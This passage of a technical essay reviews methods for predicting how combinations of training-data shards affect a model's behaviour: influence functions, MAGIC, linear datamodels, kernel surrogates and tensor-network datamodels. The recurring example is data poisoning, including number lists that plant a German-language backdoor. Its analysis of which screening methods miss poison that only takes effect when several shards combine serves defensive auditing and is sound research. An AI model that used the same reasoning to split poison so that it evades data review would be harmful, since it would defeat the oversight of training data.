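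With their illustrative constants, 5,000 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones give L = 0.76. Applying the influence formula at that trained model gives these estimates for removing either shard:

| Shard removed | Estimated change in L | Actual change in L |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned lists | −0.17 | −0.76 |
| Clean lists | −0.01 | −0.73 |

The formula makes the clean shard look almost irrelevant, although removing the shard eliminates nearly all of the effect. This is because the formula measures the slope with all 100,000 clean lists present, which is far more than necessary. L would still be 0.69 after removing 90,000 of them, and most of the drop comes when the last few thousand are removed.

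Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, try to correct the estimated shift by adding a second-order term. For a group that makes up a fraction p of the data, the extra term is

[p / (1 − p)] · (I − H⁻¹H_S) · (first-order shift)

where H_S is the average Hessian of the group's own examples and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The term is zero if the group's curvature matches that of the whole dataset. It grows with the size of the group: the factor in front is 0.11 when the group is a tenth of the data and 1 when it is half. In a test with handwritten digits and logistic regression, removing half the training data, the correction improved the correlation with real retraining by over 55%. But on deep networks, neither the original scores nor the corrected ones gave good estimates across different groups.

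Correcting the shift wouldn't help with the product example, because the shift would still be multiplied by a gradient of zero. In the ridge regression, adding a second-order term for the weight of the clean lists also helps little. It changes the estimated effect of removing them from −0.009 to −0.017, but the true effect is −0.73.

Recomputing the Hessian for the data that would remain after removal works much better. Koh and colleagues call this the one-step Newton approximation and found it very accurate in most of their experiments. It is exact for ridge regression because the loss is quadratic. It requires a new inverse for every group, which is impractical for millions of examples but might be manageable for 24 shards.

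The same choice arises before training. At the start of the ridge regression, the clean lists have zero gradient, so the whole score comes from the poisoned ones. The forecast for L is 0.03 if the reviewer computes H from the poisoned shard alone, and 0.76, the correct value, if H comes from the whole union. A reviewer who uses influence scores should therefore estimate H from all the shards, even when scoring only one. This may work less well for a real language model, whose loss isn't quadratic, but it takes little compute compared with training on the union.

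### Adding an interaction term

Heo and colleagues keep the simple estimate of the parameter shift and improve the estimate of how the behaviour responds to it. Let uⱼ = H⁻¹gⱼ for each example, let u_S be the sum of these over the group, and let H_f be the matrix of second derivatives of f. Their estimate for adding the group is

−(1/N) ∇f · u_S + (1/2N²) u_Sᵀ H_f u_S

The first part is the ordinary sum of scores. Expanding the second part gives a correction to each example's own score, plus a term for every pair:

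(1/N²) u_Aᵀ H_f u_B

If f measures harm, a positive pair term means A and B are complementary. In the product example, the pair term at the starting model is 1, so the forecast is exact. In the ridge regression, f is linear, so H_f is zero and the correction adds nothing. A reviewer who doesn't know which kind of interaction to expect would need to allow for both.

With three parameters and f = xyz, where examples A, B and C each raise one parameter by 1, the pair terms fail as well. All the first and second derivatives of f are zero at the start, so the forecast for the three examples together is 0. The true value is 1. After a warm-up that goes a tenth of the way, the ordinary scores forecast 0.03 and the corrected ones 0.27. A product of k shifts needs terms of order k. (Kernel and tensor models, fitted to the results of real training runs, can include such terms.)

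Heo and colleagues tested the correction on six combinations of dataset and model: logistic regression and a small neural network on handwritten digits, the same kind of network on images of clothing and on two regression datasets, and a larger network called ResNet-9 on colour photographs. For each, they removed 50 groups of similar examples, usually 400 examples per group, and retrained from scratch. The corrected scores had the highest rank correlation with the real effects in all six, as much as 0.67 higher than the ordinary scores. Adding the correction from Basu and colleagues made almost no difference in some cases and made the results substantially worse in others.

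They then used both kinds of score to choose 13,534 fine-tuning examples, 5% of the pool, for Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the examples with the highest ordinary scores led to worse results than choosing at random on six of seven tasks:

| Selection method | School maths problems (GSM8K) | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.75 | 63.00 |
| Ordinary influence scores | 19.35 | 57.31 |
| With the interaction term | 52.69 | 66.85 |

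The interaction term added only 0.07 GPU-hours per task. It helped mainly by avoiding redundancy, since the examples that score highest individually tend to be similar.

This is good evidence that interactions matter at the scale of a real language model, but the tests don't cover the combinations that worry a reviewer. The retraining experiments used groups of similar examples, where the likely problem is redundancy. The Llama experiment measured useful skills, and it tested whether the scores lead to a good selection, which is easier than predicting how much a given combined set of examples will change a behaviour.

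Heo and colleagues show that, for classifiers, two similar inputs tend to be redundant if they have the same label and complementary if they have different labels. This is encouraging because the clean data that made poisoned data take effect roughly fit the second case, pairing similar requests with different answers. It is unknown whether the pair term would be large for the number lists.

### Differentiating through the training run

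Most of the approximations so far are needed because the formula estimates how training would respond from a single checkpoint. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead applies the chain rule backwards through the steps of a finished training run, which gives the exact slope of f with respect to each example's weight. The model doesn't need to have reached a minimum, and there is no Hessian to invert.

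The standard test is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Experimenters remove random subsets of the training data, retrain the model, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier, while existing methods scored about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and existing methods did no better than guessing.

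For any choice of weights wᵢ, the forecast is

f(all weights 1) + Σᵢ slopeᵢ · (wᵢ − 1)

The prediction is still a sum of one fixed amount per example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) presents this as an advantage, because one set of slopes gives predictions for every possible subset. But because the amounts are fixed, shard A's score can't depend on whether shard B is present. In the product example, MAGIC would correctly forecast the effect of removing A or B alone, but would wrongly forecast a drop of 2 for removing both.

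Ilyas and Engstrom report that their predictions become less accurate as they remove more data, up to 20%, and attribute this to curvature. Even accurate predictions for random removals are weak evidence about shards, because removing a random 1% of a union leaves about 99% of every large shard in place.

The method also needs a finished run to differentiate, so a reviewer can't use it on the main run before approving it. It could be applied to a smaller run, but each test question would take 3 to 5 times as much compute as training that run.

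Influence functions also work less well over long training runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the calculation overflowed and left 44.7% of the scores without a finite value. After they limited the size of the numbers, the scores were finite but had an LDS of only 0.17 and 0.22 on two seeds, which is indistinguishable from chance with the 12 subsets they tested. In four windows of 100 steps on a larger model, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. Even in short windows, however, the rankings of individual blocks of text had almost no correlation between seeds, and only the patterns for whole types of data were similar across seeds.

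One of those types was worked examples, which show each step of a calculation. They were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, and their average score was near zero. But when Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples from a longer stretch of training, the model solved 0 of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of data at random. The test problems used the same format as the worked examples, which probably explains part of the gap. Still, the worked examples' scores nearly cancel when added together, so their sum would not have predicted the gap.

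The scores should also match the optimizer used in the real run. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that existing methods assume plain gradient descent even when the model trains with AdamW. Accounting for AdamW raised the scores' correlation with real retraining from 0.33 to 0.67 on a one-billion-parameter Llama model at a very low learning rate. At a learning rate 12 times higher, the corrected scores' correlation was only 0.28. The German backdoor appeared with AdamW but never with plain gradient descent, so scores that assume plain gradient descent would describe a run in which the harm doesn't occur.

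### What a low score allows a reviewer to say

A low score means that giving the example slightly more weight would hardly change the measured behaviour at this checkpoint. The example could still be harmful in the union, because its score may not stay low as the model trains on the other data, which is what happens when two shards are complementary. A low total for a whole shard is even weaker evidence of harmlessness, because large scores of opposite sign can cancel.

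A reviewer can check part of this by recomputing the scores at other checkpoints, such as the one model per shard that trial training already produces. In the product example, B's score is 1 instead of 0 at the model trained on A. With 24 sources, scoring the other 23 at each of the 24 trial models would cover all 276 pairs without training on any pair.

The same check would work in the ridge regression. At the model trained on poisoned lists alone, the clean lists get a large positive score, which forecasts an increase in L of about 61. That is far too large, since L can't exceed 1, but the direction is right, and a reviewer would know which pair to train on next. Nobody seems to have tried this on a harmful combination in a real language model. The check would also miss the product of three shifts, because B and C still score 0 at a model trained only on A.

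## Retraining on subsets of the shards

Influence scores approximate the effect of training on a set of shards. A reviewer can instead train a model on the set and measure its behaviour score v(S) directly. But 24 shards can form over 16 million sets, and a budget might cover only a hundred runs, even on models much smaller than the final one. The combination effects the reviewer finds therefore depend on which sets they choose.

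### Fitting a linear datamodel

One option is to choose at random. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this on a very large scale with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They drew a random half of the 50,000 training photographs, trained an image classifier on it from scratch, and recorded its output on every test photograph. They repeated this 300,000 times, which was feasible because each classifier took only 17 seconds to train. Then they used regression to fit a linear datamodel for each test photograph. For shards, it has the form

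forecast of v(S) = θ₀ + (the sum of θⱼ over every shard j in S)

Finally, they checked the forecasts against subsets that they had kept out of the regression.

If each shard enters each run independently, θⱼ is roughly the average difference in v between runs with shard j and runs without it. A linear datamodel averages shard A's effect over many random sets of other shards, so its coefficient for A includes part of any interaction involving A. This makes it different from the single-shard term c(A), which is the effect of adding A with no other shards.

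Ilyas and colleagues recorded each classifier's margin, its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one, instead of whether it was right or wrong. They chose the margin because it also reflects confidence and suits linear regression better. The nearest equivalent for a reviewer is the log-odds of a harmful answer.

A datamodel of 24 shards has only 25 numbers to fit, so a hundred runs can be enough, and fewer may be enough if most shards have no effect. According to *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin et al., 2022), the number of runs needs to grow only in proportion to k log N when k of N parts matter. Lin et al. and Ilyas et al. both use LASSO, a regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero.

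### Single shards, leave-one-out and random halves

For 24 shards, trial training on each shard alone takes 25 runs, including the baseline. Leave-one-out retraining also takes 25 runs, one on the union of all the shards and 24 that each leave out one shard. A shard's leave-one-out effect is v(union) minus v(union without the shard).

In the table, a model gives harmful answers 40% of the time if its training set meets the condition in the first column, and never otherwise. Each random half includes any given shard with probability 0.5. Effects are in percentage points.

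| Shards needed for harm | Effect of a shard alone | Leave-one-out effect | Average effect in random halves | Random halves that cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0 | 40 for each | 10 for each | 12.5% |
| A, B and C, but D can replace A | 0 | 40 for B and C, 0 for A and D | 15 for B and C, 5 for A and D | 19% |
| A or B, together with C or D | 0 | 0 | 15 for each | 56% |
| Any three of A, B, C, D and E | 0 | 0 | 15 for each | 50% |

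Single-shard tests find nothing in any of these cases. In the first case, leave-one-out retraining assigns the full 40-point effect to each of the three shards. This makes the shards easy to find, but the effects add up to 120 points, which is a poor forecast of the real total.

Leave-one-out retraining can't detect a shard's effect when the set contains a duplicate of it, as with the redundant shards C and D earlier. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) gives a short proof that if every training example has a substitute in the set, every leave-one-out effect is zero. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates the same problem with eight clustered points, where only the point alone in its cluster has a non-zero effect.

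The last two rows are the worst cases. The reviewer knows from training on the union that it's harmful, but removing any one shard doesn't change the result. The last row has the same pattern as the earlier example of five shards with 100 poisoned documents each.

Leave-one-out retraining would do better with the number lists that teach a model German, even if the 100,000 clean lists came in twenty shards. Removing the poisoned shard would eliminate the backdoor, while removing one clean shard would leave 95,000 clean lists and probably change little. The reviewer would find the poisoned shard, though not the reason it's harmful. (This is inference, since nobody has run the experiment with shards.)

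Suppose that random seeds give each measured rate an error with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the reviewer has 100 runs. Leave-one-out retraining can then use four seeds per set, so the estimate of each shard's effect has an error of about 2.1 points. Retraining on random halves uses every run to estimate every shard's effect, so the error is about 0.6 points if the effects are additive. The effect of leaving out a single training example is usually far smaller than the noise. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports that such effects can be predicted well, but only after averaging over a very large number of seeds.

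Retraining on random halves of the shards gives less noisy estimates than leave-one-out retraining, but the effects it measures are smaller. If harm needs five particular shards, the average effect of each is 2.5 points with random halves and 40 points with leave-one-out. Leave-one-out is therefore better when a reviewer expects harm to depend on a few shards that have no duplicates.

### The chance of drawing the whole group

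A random design can only reveal a harmful group if at least one run contains all of it. When each shard enters with probability p, a run contains all k members with probability p^k, and the chance that none of m runs does is

(1 − p^k)^m

For p = 0.1 and k = 3, the probability that a run includes all three shards is 1 in 1,000, so there is a 37% chance that 1,000 runs never include them together. For p = 0.5 and k = 5, the probability is 1 in 32, and the chance that 100 runs never include the whole group is 4%.

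| Size of the group, k | Chance of missing it in 100 runs, p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 91% | 6% |

It takes about 3/p^k runs to have a 95% chance of including the group at least once. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) makes the same point about groups of training examples, which can have hundreds of members, so the number of runs soon becomes impossibly large.

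Ilyas and colleagues give every subset the same size instead of including each part independently. With 24 shards and exactly 12 in each run, this lowers the probability of drawing all five members of the group from 3.1% to 1.9%, because each member takes up one of the 12 places. The chance that none of 100 runs includes the whole group rises from 4% to 15%.

Large subsets are better for finding groups whose members are all essential, but worse when shards can replace one another. In the last row of the earlier table, raising p to 0.9 reduces the average effect of each shard from 15 points to about 2, because nearly every run then includes at least three of the five shards. Ilyas and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If the training subsets are large, enough similar photographs always remain, so the datamodel gives each one little weight.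 They fitted datamodels with subsets of 10%, 20%, 50% and 75% of the data and found that the most useful size depended on the purpose. A reviewer who doesn't know which kind of group to expect should also use several sizes.

A subset that contains the whole group may still not show its effect, since v may not be monotone. If a sixth shard suppresses the harm, only 1 in 64 random halves will be harmful, and 100 runs will miss the effect 21% of the time. But training on the union never produces the harm in this case, and only 1 of the 24 leave-one-out sets does. Random subsets are therefore more useful to a reviewer who wants to know whether some mixture of the shards would be harmful.

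### How much a linear fit explains

Even when the runs include the group, a linear datamodel can represent only part of the group's effect, and a simple formula gives the size of that part.

Let v be 1 when all k shards are present and 0 otherwise. If each shard is included independently with probability p = 0.5, all k are present with probability q = 1/2^k, and the variance of v over random sets is q(1 − q).

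The best coefficient for a member is the average of v with that member minus the average without it. Without it, v is always 0. With it, the other k − 1 members are all present with probability 2q, so the coefficient is 2q. Whether a shard is present has a variance of 1/4, so its term explains (2q)² × 1/4 = q² of the variance. The shards enter independently, so the k members together explain kq², and their share of the total is

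kq² / (q(1 − q)) = k / (2^k − 1)

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) derive this result more generally in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*. They write v as a sum of terms that are uncorrelated over random sets, unlike those of the multilinear expansion, and prove that the error of the best linear fit is the sum of the squared coefficients for pairs and larger groups. When all k shards are required, the 2^k − 1 coefficients other than the constant are all the same size, and exactly k of them belong to single shards.

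The fitted datamodel also gives a forecast for the union, which works out as (k + 1)/2^k of the true effect. If the union really gives harmful answers 40% of the time and the baseline is 0%, the results are:

| Shards required | Variance explained | Linear forecast for the union |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 30% |
| 3 | 43% | 20% |
| 5 | 16% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.4% |

The datamodel improves on adding up single-shard tests, which would forecast 0% in every row. It would give a clear warning for two or three shards but practically none for ten, no matter how many runs the reviewer did.

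LASSO can make this worse. Saunshi and colleagues show that its penalty shrinks every coefficient in their expansion by the same amount and sets the smallest to zero. When the harm requires five shards, each shard's coefficient is only 2.5 points, so a strong penalty could remove all five from the datamodel.

### Why linear datamodels usually fit

Real training data rarely behaves like this example. On new random halves of CIFAR-10, the forecasts by Ilyas and colleagues correlated above 0.99 with the real margins, averaged over 100 training runs per subset. They also used the datamodels to forecast the effect of removing between 10 and 1,280 chosen photographs. The correlation was 0.96, and for a collection of satellite images it was 0.90. They acknowledged that they had little justification for why a linear function should work so well.

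These correlations pool many test photographs, so part of the agreement comes from some photographs being easier to classify than others. However, Ilyas and colleagues show the same linear relationship for three individual photographs picked at random. The results from removing groups of training photographs are less reassuring, because the groups mostly consisted of photographs that resembled the test photograph or had the largest coefficients. Such groups are more likely to contain redundant examples than complementary ones.

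Saunshi and colleagues explain the good fit with noise stability, which measures how similar a model's output remains when part of the training set changes. Let S be a random set of shards. A second set, S′, keeps each shard's status (in or out) with probability ρ and otherwise redraws it at random. The normalised noise stability is the average of v(S)·v(S′) divided by the average of v(S)², which equals 1 if v never changes.

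Each group of i shards contributes to v(S)·v(S′) in proportion to ρ^i, so the contributions of large groups shrink fastest. If the stability is nonetheless high, large groups can't account for much of v. In exact terms,

unexplained share of the average v(S)² ≤ (1 − stability) / (1 − ρ²)

Saunshi and colleagues argue that stability should be high when training data is plentiful, because two overlapping training sets share a common core and differ only in random additions, which should rarely change the answer to a test question. They estimated the stability of the margin for 1,000 test examples, and about 44% had values above 0.9. By a separate estimate, nearly half had an unexplained share below 10%. The fit was worse for examples near the decision boundary, where the classifier scored two answers almost equally.

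This explains well why linear datamodels fit on average, but it is not very informative about harmful combinations. The bound divides by the average of v(S)², which includes the constant part of v. At ρ = 0.05, one of the paper's values, S and S′ are nearly independent. A stability of 0.9 then means that at least 89% of the average v(S)² comes from the constant, so the output hardly depends on the training set and a constant function fits it well.

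A datamodel with such a constant can easily miss a harmful group. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 3% of the time, or 40% if five particular shards are all present, and the reviewer fits a linear datamodel to the log-odds. The unexplained share is only about 2%, which would be among the better fits in the experiment. Yet the datamodel predicts a rate of about 5% for the union, when the actual rate is 40%.

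Linear datamodels do less well in tests on language models and on tasks with known interactions. Heidari and colleagues trained small transformers to answer questions that require three relations in a row, with different shards supplying the relations. A linear datamodel of 24 shards had a normalised error of 0.687 after 512 runs and 0.669 after 1,024, where 1 is presumably the error from always guessing the average. Doubling the runs barely reduced the error, which suggests that the linear form was the problem. When they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on different selections of sport and music facts, the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in held-out runs.

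Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, found both outcomes in simple classifiers. In one where the effects were nearly additive, the linear coefficients had a correlation of 0.98 with leave-one-out retraining. In another, they varied which training examples near the decision boundary the classifier saw. Certain combinations flipped its answer, and the linear datamodel missed this. (They and Heidari and colleagues both propose datamodels that include interactions.)

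Changing the scale used to measure effects sometimes removes the interaction. Saunshi and colleagues consider a classifier whose probability of a correct answer rises steeply once it has seen enough related examples. When most training sets already contain enough, removing one example barely changes that probability, but removing a large group lowers it sharply. The group's effect on the probability can be exponentially larger than the sum of the individual effects. In log-odds, their example is exactly linear, so the individual effects add up to the group's effect. Using log-odds could help a reviewer with poison that accumulates, provided that the log-odds rise steadily with the dose and the test can measure very small probabilities.

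### A rare failure in a good average

With ten required shards and random halves, only about 1 run in 1,000 is harmful, so the linear datamodel's typical error (the square root of its mean squared error) is 1.2 points, well below the seed noise of 3 points assumed earlier. Its forecast for the union is still wrong by almost 40 points. This barely affects the typical error because the union is one set among millions, and a random design gives it almost no weight.

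The reviewer should therefore look at each run's residual (the measured rate minus the forecast), not only at the average size of the residuals. When harm requires five shards, the forecast for a random half that contains all five is 7.5% and the measured rate is 40%, so the residual is 32.5 points, about eleven times the seed noise. Runs missing any of the five have residuals of at most 5 points in either direction, apart from noise. About 3 runs in 100 should contain all five and stand out.

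The regression hides some of this, because each run pulls the datamodel towards its own result. With 100 runs and 25 fitted numbers, this shrinks a typical residual by about a quarter. The reviewer can avoid the shrinkage by predicting each run's result from a datamodel fitted to the other 99.

A large residual might also come from an unlucky seed, so the next step is to retrain on the same set with new seeds. If the harm persists, the shards in that set are candidates for the harmful group. A random half of 24 shards that contains the five would leave about 14 or 15 candidates on average. Three such runs would have about seven shards in common. Finding the exact group takes further runs chosen for that purpose.

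The reviewer should always add the union to the random sets, at whatever model size their compute allows. With ten required shards, 100 random halves would probably include no harmful run, and so no large residual. A single run on the union would have a residual of nearly 40 points.

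## Fitting models that include interactions between shards

With a linear datamodel, a large harmful combination shows up mainly in the residuals of runs that contain it. A function with interaction terms could in principle predict the results of training on untested sets, including the union. But the full expansion for 24 shards has over 16 million terms, and a reviewer may have only a few hundred runs. The reviewer therefore has to determine most of the terms by making an assumption about the shape of v.

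### Assumptions that shrink the expansion

The simplest assumption is that v has low degree, meaning it includes interactions only among small groups of shards. If v has no terms beyond pairs, a model of 24 shards has 301 coefficients: a constant, 24 for single shards and 276 for pairs. Including triples brings the total to 2,325, groups of four to 12,951, and groups of five to 55,455. Ridge regression can fit more coefficients than there are runs, but its penalty sets a term's coefficient to zero if no run contains all the shards in that term.

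Another assumption is sparsity, which allows large groups to matter as long as only a few terms are non-zero. A common method adds one term at a time, choosing the one that best explains the remaining error. Sparsity suits harm that needs one particular group of shards, but redundancy produces many terms. When any three of five shards are enough, as in the earlier example of shards with 100 poisoned documents each, the expansion has 16 non-zero terms.

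A reviewer can also assume that v is smooth, meaning that sets differing in only a few shards have similar scores, or that it has low tensor rank, meaning that it is a sum of a few products. Neither assumption strictly limits how many shards can interact.

### Kernel surrogates

Zhang and colleagues build their datamodel, the kernel surrogate, on smoothness. A kernel measures how similar two sets are:

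k(S, S′) = exp(−γ · number of shards in one set but not the other)

The forecast for a new set is a weighted sum of its similarities to the m sets already scored:

forecast of v(S) = θ₁·k(S₁, S) + … + θₘ·k(Sₘ, S)

The weights are θ = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where K is the matrix of similarities between the scored sets, y is the vector of their scores, and λ controls the trade-off between a smooth function and an exact match to the scores.

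A function of this form can match any v exactly if the fit includes every possible set. With a few hundred sets, the part of v it misses depends on γ. Zhang and colleagues set γ by default to 1 divided by the number of parts, which is 1/24 here. Multiplying out the kernel gives interactions among k shards a weight proportional to tanh(γ/2)ᵏ, so each extra shard cuts the weight by a factor of about 48. The fit will therefore attribute the results to single shards and pairs wherever possible.

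A larger γ penalises large groups less, but it also makes distant sets less informative about each other. The union of 24 shards differs from a random half by about 12 shards. Their similarity is 0.61 with γ = 1/24 but 0.000006 with γ = 1, so random halves would provide almost no information about the union with γ = 1.

On CIFAR-10 photographs divided into 50 parts, the kernel had a residual error of 1.0, compared with 4.4 for a linear datamodel. Polynomial kernels of degree two and three had errors of 1.6 and 2.7, respectively.

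The main comparison uses the LDS, the rank correlation between forecasts and real results on sampled sets:

| Task | Linear | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| A quadratic formula modulo 97 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Coin-flip puzzles | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Ten simulated robot tasks | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The five relative gains average about 25%, the improvement that Zhang and colleagues report. They describe it in the abstract as a gain in correlation with leave-one-out retraining, but the results are for the LDS. The largest gain, on addition, is also the least certain, since the kernel's score there has a standard deviation of 0.12 over five runs. The samples are also small. For the arithmetic and robot tasks, the team drew 50 sets and used 40 of them to fit the datamodel. The film-review and coin-flip tasks involve no training, because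 the "parts" are worked examples in Qwen3-8B's prompt.

### Estimating the runs from gradients

Fitting a kernel to real training runs costs as much as fitting a linear datamodel to them. Zhang and colleagues avoid most of that cost by estimating the result of each run. If W₀ is the model's parameters before training and W its parameters afterwards, they approximate its output f on any example by

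f(W) ≈ f(W₀) + ∇f(W₀) · (W − W₀)

With this approximation, training a classifier on a set becomes a logistic regression with the gradients as inputs. The reviewer computes and compresses the gradients once, after which each set takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor.

The approximation's average error was between 0.43% and 2.40% on four kinds of task. The abstract gives less than 2%, but the error on modular arithmetic was higher. On language models with up to 34 billion parameters, the error was below 2%. Those tests changed the examples in the prompt and took gradients with respect to the numbers that represent the prompt, without changing the models' parameters, so the result is not evidence about fine-tuning a large model.

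An estimate that is first-order in the parameters can sometimes detect a behaviour that appears only after substantial training, depending on where the interaction comes from. In the ridge regression for homeopathic learning, the behaviour is linear and only the parameter shifts interact. The gradient method solves a new regression for every set, so with the right penalty it would give the correct L both for the poisoned lists alone and for the two shards together.

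In the earlier product example, f = xy, the gradient at the starting point is zero, so the estimate is the same for every set, no matter how far training would move x and y. Fitting a kernel to those estimates therefore reveals no interaction.

The real German backdoor would probably be hard for this method, because plain gradient descent never produced it, and a regression with the same penalty on every parameter resembles plain gradient descent more than it resembles AdamW. This is an inference that nobody seems to have tested. A reviewer could check the method by actually training on a few of the sets, including some large ones, and comparing the measured rates with the estimates.

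One of the team's own experiments shows how training can make these approximations worse. The team trained a small transformer on the quadratic formula, and the curvature of its loss kept increasing during training. The linear datamodel's LDS eventually fell to 0.01, while the kernel remained accurate. This favours a kernel over a linear datamodel, but a first-order estimate from the starting parameters is least reliable when curvature is high.

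### Rank instead of degree

Heidari and colleagues make a different assumption in their tensor network datamodels. Let zⱼ be 1 if shard j is in the set and 0 if it isn't. The simplest function of the kind they use is a single product:

v(S) = (α₁ + β₁z₁)(α₂ + β₂z₂) … (α_d + β_d·z_d)

Each product has one factor per shard, and that factor has one value if the shard is present and another if it is absent. The CP rank of v is the smallest number of these products that add up to v. For 24 shards, 48 numbers define each product.

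Suppose a behaviour needs shards 1, 2, 3 and 4, so that v = z₁z₂z₃z₄. Its interaction degree is four, and a general polynomial of that degree has 12,951 coefficients to fit. But its rank is one, with α = 0 and β = 1 for the four required shards and α = 1 and β = 0 for the other twenty. If the behaviour has a baseline rate of 3% and a rate of 40% when all four shards are present, then v = 3 + 37z₁z₂z₃z₄, which has rank two. The rank would still be two if the behaviour needed fourteen shards.

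Low degree doesn't guarantee low rank, either. If each of 24 shards adds its own positive amount to a baseline of zero, v has degree one but CP rank 24.

Redundancy between shards raises the CP rank, because each requirement that more than one shard can meet doubles it. The earlier example, a behaviour that needs either shard 1 or 2 together with either shard 3 or 4, has two such requirements and therefore a rank of four. Ten such requirements would give a rank of 1,024.

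The other form that Heidari and colleagues use, a tensor train, handles this better. It processes the shards in a fixed order and keeps a short list of numbers, which it updates at each shard in one of two ways, depending on whether that shard is in the set. The rank at each point is the length of the list. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the redundant example never needs more than two numbers, and neither does an additive v with any number of shards. But in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, the redundant example needs four numbers at the halfway point, because either requirement may still be unmet. A reviewer therefore needs to know which shards can replace one another to choose the order.

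### Tests of the tensor models

The main test is the last section's reasoning task, which has 24 shards. Each question chains three additions that wrap round at 31, such as 2 + 4 = 6, 6 + 7 = 13 and 13 + 3 = 16, with code words in place of the numbers being added. For each chain, three interchangeable shards teach one code word, three others teach another, and every model learns the third from background data. The score is the log-probability of the correct final answer. The team trained a small transformer from scratch on each random selection of shards, then tested the datamodels on 256 other selections.

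| Datamodel | Normalised error, 512 runs | Normalised error, 1,024 runs | Error after removing every shard that teaches one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Up to pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Up to triples | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Up to triples, sparse | 0.635 | 0.271 | 6.29 |
| Kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| CP | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

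Both tensor models did better with 512 runs than any other datamodel did with 1,024. All of these results, including the kernel's, come from real training runs.

The task suits the tensor models, though. In the ideal case, the function for each chain has degree six but CP rank four, and a tensor train in the right order needs ranks of at most two. The useful combinations are also common, since a random half of the shards has a 77% chance of including at least one teacher for each code word, but a reviewer may be looking for a combination that appears in only one run in a thousand.

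The last column, from the fits to 1,024 runs, shows that accuracy on random selections is not enough to judge any of these methods. The sparse polynomial forecast random selections better than the polynomial with only pairs, but its error was about three times as large when the team removed all the shards that taught one word. Those sets contain 21 of the 24 shards, far more than the random halves used for fitting, and the union contains all 24.

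The gains were smaller on more ordinary fine-tuning. With the sport and music facts, the CP model explained 66.8% of the variance (R²) in held-out runs, compared with 57.9% for the linear datamodel. Averaging several CP fits raised the CP model's figure to 73.4%. Adding only pair terms to the linear datamodel lowered its figure slightly, to 56.5%.

In the third test, RoBERTa, an older language model, learned to sort news stories from the AG News collection by topic. Heidari and colleagues had no particular reason to expect strong interactions among many shards. They measured how well each datamodel recovered the shards' average effects, not how well it predicted results for new sets. With 128 runs, the tensor train's median error for average effects in random halves was 0.163, compared with 0.170 for the linear datamodel and 0.174 for CP. Across different numbers of runs, the polynomial and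 kernel datamodels did better than the tensor models.

Average effects are useful once a datamodel fits well. For each shard, Heidari and colleagues define a curve of its average effect when every other shard is present with probability t. At t = 0 this is the effect of the shard alone, at t = 0.5 its average effect in random halves, and at t = 1 its leave-one-out effect. If harm occurs at a rate of 40% only when five particular shards are all present, the curve for each of them is 40t⁴, which matches the earlier figures of 0, 2.5 and 40 points. A fitted tensor model gives the whole curve without further training, although the value at t = 1 depends on the model's predictions for sets with all or nearly all the shards.

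### A map with recorded predictions

Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, tested a simpler datamodel more strictly, by recording their predictions before training the models that would test them. They used GPT-5-mini to turn neuroscience papers into eight kinds of exercise, including definitions, multi-hop questions (which take several steps of reasoning) and critiques of methods. In each run, they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples divided equally among some of these kinds, then tested it on a kind left out of its training.

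For each kind of test, they fitted an additive datamodel with one coefficient per kind of training exercise. They call the table of these coefficients a transfer map. It is directed, meaning the effect of A-type exercises on B-type tests can differ from the effect of B-type exercises on A-type tests. With Qwen3-32B, replacing an average source with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 points, but adding multi-hop questions to the training mix lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. Replacing an average source with critiques lowered multi-hop accuracy by 9.7 points.

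These are effects of one source on one test, so they aren't combination effects. They still matter to a reviewer because the similarity between a shard and harmful data is the same in both directions, so it can't represent effects that differ by direction.

Siboni and Rostami also added a term for every pair of sources. This raised the share of variance explained on unseen mixtures from 0.768 to 0.840 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.746 to 0.849 for Mistral-24B. When Qwen3-32B trained on summaries of cancer research instead, adding the terms lowered the share from 0.557 to 0.522. Each fit estimated 29 numbers from 52 mixtures, so some of the pair terms could easily be noise. Using the pair terms to choose mixtures didn't consistently improve the results.

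They also prove that no fit of this kind can distinguish an equal interaction between every pair of shards from harm that rises in proportion to the number of pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for a set of n shards. For example, if all 276 pair terms for 24 shards are 0.1 points, they add up to about 28 points for the union, but the cause could simply be that larger sets involve more training. Only differences between the pair terms point to particular shards.

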